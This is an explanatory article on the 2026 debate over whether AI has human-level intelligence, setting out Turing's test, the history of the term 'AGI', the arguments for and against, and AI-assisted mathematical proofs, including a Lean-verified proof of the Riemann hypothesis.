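# Does AI already have human-level intelligence? Yes, no and qualified answers

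## The question and what it leaves open

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has human-level intelligence, roughly, if it can think, learn and solve problems about as well as people do. In 2026 philosophers, AI researchers and company heads disagreed publicly about whether AI already had it. They often agreed on what the systems could do but disagreed on what "human-level intelligence" requires.

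In February, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a cognitive scientist answered yes in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Within days, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) replied that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another, because "human-level intelligence" covers a tangle of related abilities. Company heads then made larger claims about the singularity, by which they mean the point after which people can no longer keep up with machines that improve themselves. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". In the summer, Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the singularity itself had arrived.

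On 3 September OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for human-level general AI. He left users to decide whether Astra met that definition, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had a commercial interest in the answer because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at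 the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

The year's most recent exchange, reported in El Cronista (2026), came in November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Such a proof is considered established only after other mathematicians have checked it. On 22 November Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice.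 NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply in full.

### Turing's replacement of the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a question about a game. He thought it would be dangerous to start by defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage determined what the words mean, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, and he found that absurd.

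In the imitation game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman and puts questions to both. They type their replies so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or looks. The interrogator has to say which of them is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The game therefore compares the machine with people, since the man's success at misleading the interrogator is the standard the machine has to meet.

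Later in the paper, Turing moved to a version in which the machine plays against a man. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. He now called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing saw that the substitute was imperfect. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore stronger evidence that a machine thinks than failing is that it doesn't.

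He also held that the new question was not quite definite until someone specified what counts as a machine, and he allowed only digital computers. He asked whether there are imaginable computers that would do well, not how the computers of 1950 would do. The *Nature* comment has "already" in its title, so its question is about particular systems at a particular date, and evidence about those systems has to decide it.

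### Where the terms came from

Turing's paper does not explicitly discuss human-level intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, counts one use of "intelligence" in Turing's paper after the title. "Human-level AI" and "strong AI" became labels for research that still aimed to build a broadly capable machine while most of the field worked on separate, specialised problems.

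The origin of "AGI" is better documented. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "artificial general intelligence", which became the book's title. Goertzel had a reason to avoid "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one, and using the term for an engineering aim would have brought in that dispute.

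Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. His definition would also cover a machine far more capable than any person.

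The term "AGI" has become even looser. George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026 that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported within days of Astra's release. Someone who says AGI is here may therefore not be contradicting someone who says it isn't.

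### Generality, level and superintelligence

Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level as one measure. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and level is how well it does them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at everything else, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Neither measure predicts the other, and a claim of human-level general intelligence has to establish both.

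The distinction explains how a yes answer could come as early as 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in *Noema*. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than later machines and had far less memory, but it was already general-purpose because people could program it for different kinds of problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had likewise achieved generality and that better performance would follow. A reader can accept this and still deny that the 2023 models were at the human level, because the argument is about the range of tasks the models could do, not how well they did them.

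Superintelligence, by contrast, is a claim about level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's critique of the singularity announcements, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is much higher than human level, so evidence that AI is not superintelligent need not be evidence that it falls short of human level. Musk's November post was about superintelligence, but LeCun's reply compared AI with a teenager and a child, so it bears on the human level too. Huang treated the claims separately, dismissing talk of the singularity as "made up" shortly before he declared that AGI had arrived.

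### How a test compares a machine with people

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns language models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, played a large part in September. It places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal. To judge a system's score against the human level, researchers also need a human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same test. On ARC-AGI-3, human testers solve essentially every environment.

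A model also needs software, called a harness, to take a test. The harness gives the model its tools, memory and turns, and can change the result a great deal. Business Standard reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which removes a model's reasoning after each move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. People remember what they have just tried, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs, but the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

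Even the higher score does not settle the question. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the test's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

### Six open points

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age what OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" means: which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools. Each of these is an open point, meaning something the original question leaves unstated that can change the answer. Six open points matter most.

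1. Which system? If one program proves theorems and another drives a taxi, then AI as a whole can do both, though no single system can.
2. Which people? A system that does mathematics better than most adults but worse than professional mathematicians passes against the first group and fails against the second.
3. Which tasks? LeCun's example of driving counts against a yes answer if physical skills belong to the comparison, and drops out if only work at a keyboard does.
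4. How do the results combine? Suppose that 100 is the human level and a system scores 180, 140 and 40 on three abilities: its average of 120 passes, and its lowest score fails.
5. What reliability and help does the comparison allow? Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which clears a bar set at 50 per cent and misses one set at 90. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much depends on the memory it may keep.
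6. Do results alone count? The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the discussion at Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table large enough to hold a good reply to anything an interrogator could type; it passes if only the replies matter, and fails if intelligence depends on how a system produces them.

A reading is a version of the question that specifies all six points. It has a yes or no answer in principle, even if nobody has yet made the measurement needed to find it. "Does AI have human-level intelligence?" is not a reading. "Is Astra AGI?" is not one either, because it specifies only the system and leaves whoever answers to fill in the other five points.

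Turing's 1950 prediction is almost fully specified. The system is a digital computer with a store of about a billion binary digits, and the tasks are whatever an interrogator can ask in five minutes of typed conversation. The interrogator judges only the typed answers and gives a single verdict, man or machine, so no rule for combining scores is needed. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly, which sets how often the machine must succeed. He doesn't specify what sort of man the other player is, though a dull opponent would make the machine's task easier.

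In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that interrogators in a test of this kind took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, as Erika Johnson reports in the university's account of the *Nature* comment. That rate is far higher than Turing had asked for, although GPT-4.5 is also a far larger system than the one he described. Philosophers still disagreed. Several who replied to the comment at Daily Nous rejected Turing's version of the sixth point, and for them no score in the imitation game could have settled the question.

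## The case for answering yes

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks answered yes in *Nature* in February. They argue mainly from fairness, saying that people credit one another with general intelligence on certain grounds and that the same grounds now apply to language models. They do not rest their case on the imitation game, and they treat good conversation as the lowest grade of evidence.

### The argument from a common standard

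The four first define a generally intelligent system, informally, as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Readers quoted this definition in the discussion at Daily Nous. The argument that follows has four premises.

1. General intelligence is breadth plus sufficient depth. In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson explains breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains.
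2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a design like the human brain's. No individual person is perfect or can do every cognitive task, and the brain is only one possible design.
3. People credit one another with general intelligence by inference from behaviour. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. No single test is decisive, but the evidence from conversation and problem-solving accumulates.
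4. The behaviour of current language models supports the same inference, and the evidence is often stronger than what people ask of each other.

If the premises hold, current models have general intelligence by the standard that people apply to each other. Chen and three co-authors conclude that, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, the models have it too. A reader could accept that and still deny that humans have general intelligence, but the four set this view aside as too far removed from most debate about AI.

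The word "individual" is important because Chen and his colleagues compare a model with one person, not with the combined abilities of humanity. They complain that company heads often ask for more, such as perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, because they are thinking about profit.

The four concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. But clear cases help least near the threshold, so the argument works only if current models are well past it.

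The four also answer objections by comparing models with individual people. Models assert falsehoods, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. Models need far more data than children to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

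This method takes the defects one at a time, while a model has all of them at once. Hawking could hardly move, but he set his own goals and had learned to speak from far less language than a model needs. Although a person can lack any one of these abilities and still be generally intelligent, a system that lacks all of them might not be. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, comes closer to a human case with several defects by comparing models with neurological patients, such as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. He would still call such patients generally intelligent, but they acquired most of their abilities before they fell ill.

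The inference from behaviour to intelligence is also disputable, because Maudlin's look-up table would behave well without being intelligent. Bergen himself says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The case for yes must therefore rely mainly on what the models do.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and his colleagues sort that behaviour into three increasingly demanding tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem-solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

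In February they argued that frontier models, the most capable at the time, had met the Turing-test and expert tiers. The evidence for the expert tier is uneven. An olympiad gold medal is easy to verify because the contest has official problems and a marking scheme. There is no comparable test for competent practical reasoning, yet the claim that the models are broadly capable depends on it as much as on mathematics.

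A yes answer does not require AI to reach the superhuman tier. Very few people have made a revolutionary discovery, yet people still credit the rest with general intelligence. A breakthrough by an AI system would still strengthen the claim that AI has depth, at least in the domain of the breakthrough.

### An earlier yes, from range alone

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a shorter argument for yes in 2023, which was that AI became general with language models. A chess program can only play chess, however well it plays. A language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions, and its users can set it new tasks by describing them.

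The conclusion Chen and his colleagues draw in *Nature* depends on the models performing strongly in each domain, so a serious weakness in any one of them counts against it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 argument allows for many such weaknesses. They compared language models to ENIAC, an early computer that was general-purpose despite its faults. Their argument therefore supports a yes only for someone who uses "AGI" to mean a wide range of abilities, whatever their level, while Chen and his colleagues also try to show that the models reach a human level.

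### Mathematics after February

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. Unsolved maths problems are a good test of this prediction because nobody has written a solution that a model could have memorised.

The evidence was modest when the comment appeared. In the discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* at Leiter Reports, one reader asked whether models solved new problems with new ideas or only applied known techniques. Another cited a recent paper on a few problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and thought the answer was somewhere in between but closer to known techniques.

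Much stronger results followed. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, no language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem before. In July, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, by Understanding AI's count.

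A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, came between these. Whether smooth solutions of these equations can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that solutions can break down without such a force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

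Of these examples, the unit distance result may be the most useful for judging what AI can do by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that OpenAI's model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans, but thought no human should get credit for the solution. The result shows that a language model can solve a new problem. A critic can still say that the model recombined known ideas, but mathematicians do that too. The result does not show whether the model understood what it was doing.

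### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer further along the number line. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related their distribution to the points where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis states that every such point, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

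VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the generalised version is true.

#### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic logical axioms. The kernel applies fixed rules and uses none of a language model's statistical guesswork, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, so a plausible but faulty argument should not get past it.

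Even after a proof passes a checker, the theorem in the code may differ from the real Riemann hypothesis, or the checker may have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026), addresses both risks. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools then compared his theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Several proof checkers, including some written by third parties in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, a formal argument that takes set theory for granted shows that no faulty proof could get past them.

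The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked it independently and found no errors. The theorem is therefore very likely true, and the code very likely proves it.

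On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims. Both proofs may also be right, but at release their statements lacked the human vetting that the Riemann proof's statement had.

#### What Alpöge contributed

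Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how long the series needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

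This division of labour comes from Alpöge's own account. He has not released his prompts or his computing budget, and his announcement did not state which version of Claude he used. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the day after the company first sold shares to the public. None of this affects the correctness of the proof, but it makes Claude's share of the work hard to measure.

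Outside observers credit Alpöge with a large part in the result. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Quanta Magazine judges that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. In August Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis itself, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

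The proof is evidence of what an exceptional mathematician and Claude can do together, so crediting all of it to Claude would make a comparison with an unaided person misleading. Claude's part still matters, because Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since his student days and the crucial steps came only with Claude.

#### What remains unsettled

Mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true without yet knowing why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, making this point. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages, far too long for anyone to read with care. Alpöge at first gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that it was a joke.

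Work on a readable version has moved quickly. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write an incomplete 265-page account of the main ideas. Other people have written expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with much help from AI. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, at about the start of December nobody had completed a full independent human review or documented a serious error.

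The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as open, but this reflects its procedure and is not a sign that mathematicians have found a fault in the claimed proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

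De Toffoli and Duede make a more basic objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude have not yet proved the hypothesis in the full sense. The objection concerns what mathematicians want from a proof and does not affect the verification. It separates two abilities relevant to human-level intelligence, finding a correct argument and explaining it, and the evidence that AI has the first is much stronger.

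A rival proof may show that the result was within human reach. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but it is incomplete and mathematicians are still working through it.

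#### Whether it reaches the superhuman tier

The proof counts as a revolutionary breakthrough if solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years is enough, but this is less certain if a breakthrough must also introduce deep new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's analysis suggests a new connection, because it links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which come from other parts of number theory and geometry. Mathematicians have not had time to judge what else the connection will lead to, and nobody outside the project knows how much of it came from Claude.

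Breakthroughs elsewhere in science are harder to establish. A physicist on OpenAI's research staff wrote a paper on quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, but VentureBeat describes the paper as unverified and contested. Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy for defining the standard theory of particle physics on a grid of points, and Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig calls the result more an answer in principle than in practice.

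The strongest evidence since February shows greater ability in mathematics, where software can check an answer, but adds little about other fields. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chen and his colleagues need evidence from beyond mathematics to justify answering yes, and for that they still depend on the broader evidence of the expert tier.

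### Story's objection: the definition changes

The argument may be faulty even if the evidence is as good as the four claim. Daniel Story argues at Daily Nous that they change their definition of AGI partway through. They first define it by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics reply that some of those tasks involve the body, they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric. He argues that a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI as they define it, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control.

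The best reply is that the four never meant the definition to be final. According to a passage that a reader quoted at Leiter Reports, they refine the concept by drawing on real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulating a definition. By this method, a definition is too narrow if it excludes an alien that talks sensibly about every subject and that people would call generally intelligent. Hawking's case is another reason to revise the definition, since counting motor control would imply that paralysis makes a person less generally intelligent.

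The reply avoids a contradiction, but it narrows the conclusion. The four can now claim only that models do almost all the human cognitive tasks that remain once bodily tasks are excluded. It also isn't obvious which tasks to exclude. Driving, LeCun's example, requires moving a steering wheel, but also seeing what is happening on the road and predicting what other drivers will do. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but it gives no reason to exclude perception and judgement as well.

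### Conner's objection: from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent"

Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, accepts that people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent. But he argues that this doesn't help the four show that models are *generally* intelligent, because a being could be intelligent in some respects and still lack what general intelligence requires. He also objects to the example of Hawking, because Hawking was an embodied human being who set his own goals throughout his life.

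Chen and his colleagues can answer by describing the cases more fully. They also imagine an entity that responds accurately to any question but never acts physically. Since the questions can be about mathematics, history, practical advice or anything else, someone who calls this entity intelligent is judging a being of very wide ability, and could easily go on to call it generally intelligent. The same goes for the brain in a vat if it belonged to an ordinary adult the day before and can still talk.

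This answers the charge that the four confuse two words, but Conner has a stronger point about goals. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The four grant that language models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as answering accurately but only when asked. The comparison will persuade people who already think accurate answers on every subject are enough. Anyone who shares Conner's view of goals will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, so the four need a separate argument that general intelligence doesn't require forming goals.

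## The case for answering no

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered Chen and his colleagues with a short response in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They accept that language models get high benchmark scores and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but deny that such successes are enough to show general intelligence.

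### The argument from the original meaning

Their argument has four steps.

1. The term "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Success on benchmarks does not show that a system has this competence.
3. Current systems do not have it. They lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up, judge and correct their work.
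4. People who say that AGI has arrived have therefore changed what the term means, usually to high test scores or economic usefulness.

The answer no follows from the original meaning of "AGI" and the shortcomings of current systems. The point about benchmarks removes evidence that the yes side might otherwise use. The charge of changing the meaning applies only to the term "AGI". Someone could accept the term's whole history and still answer yes to whether AI has human-level intelligence, which is the question in the title of the *Nature* comment.

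The three give several reasons to distrust benchmarks. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on closely similar material. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. In recent medical studies, models became unstable after minor changes to the questions, yet answered correctly even when key information was missing, probably because they had learned something about the test instead of the medicine.

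Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that Chen and his three co-authors treat passing the Turing test as evidence of AGI. This criticism only partly succeeds, because Chen's group puts the test in its lowest tier of evidence, and doubts about chatbots and gullible judges don't weaken the evidence from olympiads.

The three also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. That doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a 2025 study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote, language models often agreed with human judges about the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, but the models tended to answer confidently. This overconfidence is a difference in behaviour, so it counts against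 the models even for someone who cares only about results.

### What Legg and Hutter defined

The three cite *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for the original meaning of AGI. Legg had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel. He and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

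They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess becomes an environment if winning brings a reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and no environment can pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's universal intelligence is then a weighted sum:

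Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

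Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue's expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight in the sum and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It therefore ranks below a simple program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

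The historical premise is right on its main point. Legg and Hutter's influential early definition did require flexibility, and a machine built for a fixed list of tests would do badly under it. But their definition differs in three ways from the standard that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors apply.

Legg and Hutter's measure is a continuous scale with no threshold for human-level intelligence. They suspect that people might not score very high on it compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The measure also doesn't require agents to form their own goals, since the rewards in each environment determine what the agent has to achieve. The lack of independent goals, which the three count against language models, would lower a model's score only if it led to worse results.

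The sharpest difference is over whether a system's inner workings matter. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". In reply to the look-up table objection, which Maudlin also raises, they said they did not care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided it succeeded across many environments. The three critics therefore cannot use Legg and Hutter's definition to support their argument that similar behaviour may conceal different processes, and they need a separate reason why the process matters.

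Calculating a score can't settle the dispute either, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure was not straightforward. The weights are also disputable. They come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

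The term AGI never had a single original standard that everybody later abandoned. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, although the three describe economic definitions as a recent weakening of the term.

### What the results of 2026 changed

Some of the reply's claims about current systems are now outdated, including those about long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at the testing organisation METR, discusses 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The researcher no longer found it plausible that, by the end of the year, AI agents would still fail half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours.

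The progress is clearest where a computer can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* limits the claim in its title to software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. The quality of fiction is harder to check. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewed whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing game. According to the AI models Sol and Fable, which the forecaster consulted, it clearly could not yet. So it is now too broad to say that AI struggles with long tasks, but it may still struggle with those where success is a matter of judgement.

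The reply's argument about mathematics is also weaker now. The three dismissed solutions to some of Erdős's problems as quick searches through known techniques, and said some had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many people had tried to prove. After the proof, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued that raw intelligence was no longer the obstacle to further progress, according to Tesla Mag's *La superintelligence arrive* (2026). But Alpöge chose the approach to the proof, so the result doesn't refute the claim that AI systems depend on people to formulate their tasks.

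Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of how it handles new problems, because it has to work out the rules for itself. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra needed on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers, which memorised answers can't easily explain. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called it "meaningful progress towards generalization".

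The general warning about benchmarks has held up well. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found Astra no better than its predecessor on an index of general reasoning, and Astra ranked lower on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest score. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back.

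The reply's economic evidence is older, and includes studies from 2023 that found AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. None of these studies examined the systems of late 2026. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on a test of multistep business workflows, according to Live Science's account of OpenAI's figures, which shows some ability but is far from dependable. In any case, small economic effects are weak evidence against human-level intelligence, because firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

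The reply's claims about reliability and dependence on people have held up better. The gap between solving 14 long tasks sometimes and four reliably is large, and Chen and his colleagues themselves accept that models do not form independent goals. These shortcomings support answering no only if one thinks human-level intelligence requires reliability or independence.

### LeCun, Hassabis and Goertzel

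LeCun also answers no, but he argues from physical skills rather than the history of a word. In his November reply to Musk, he said AI had not mastered skills such as driving despite "billions of hours of training data". NDTV also quotes him as saying that no robot comes "close to doing what an 8 year old can do with no prior training".

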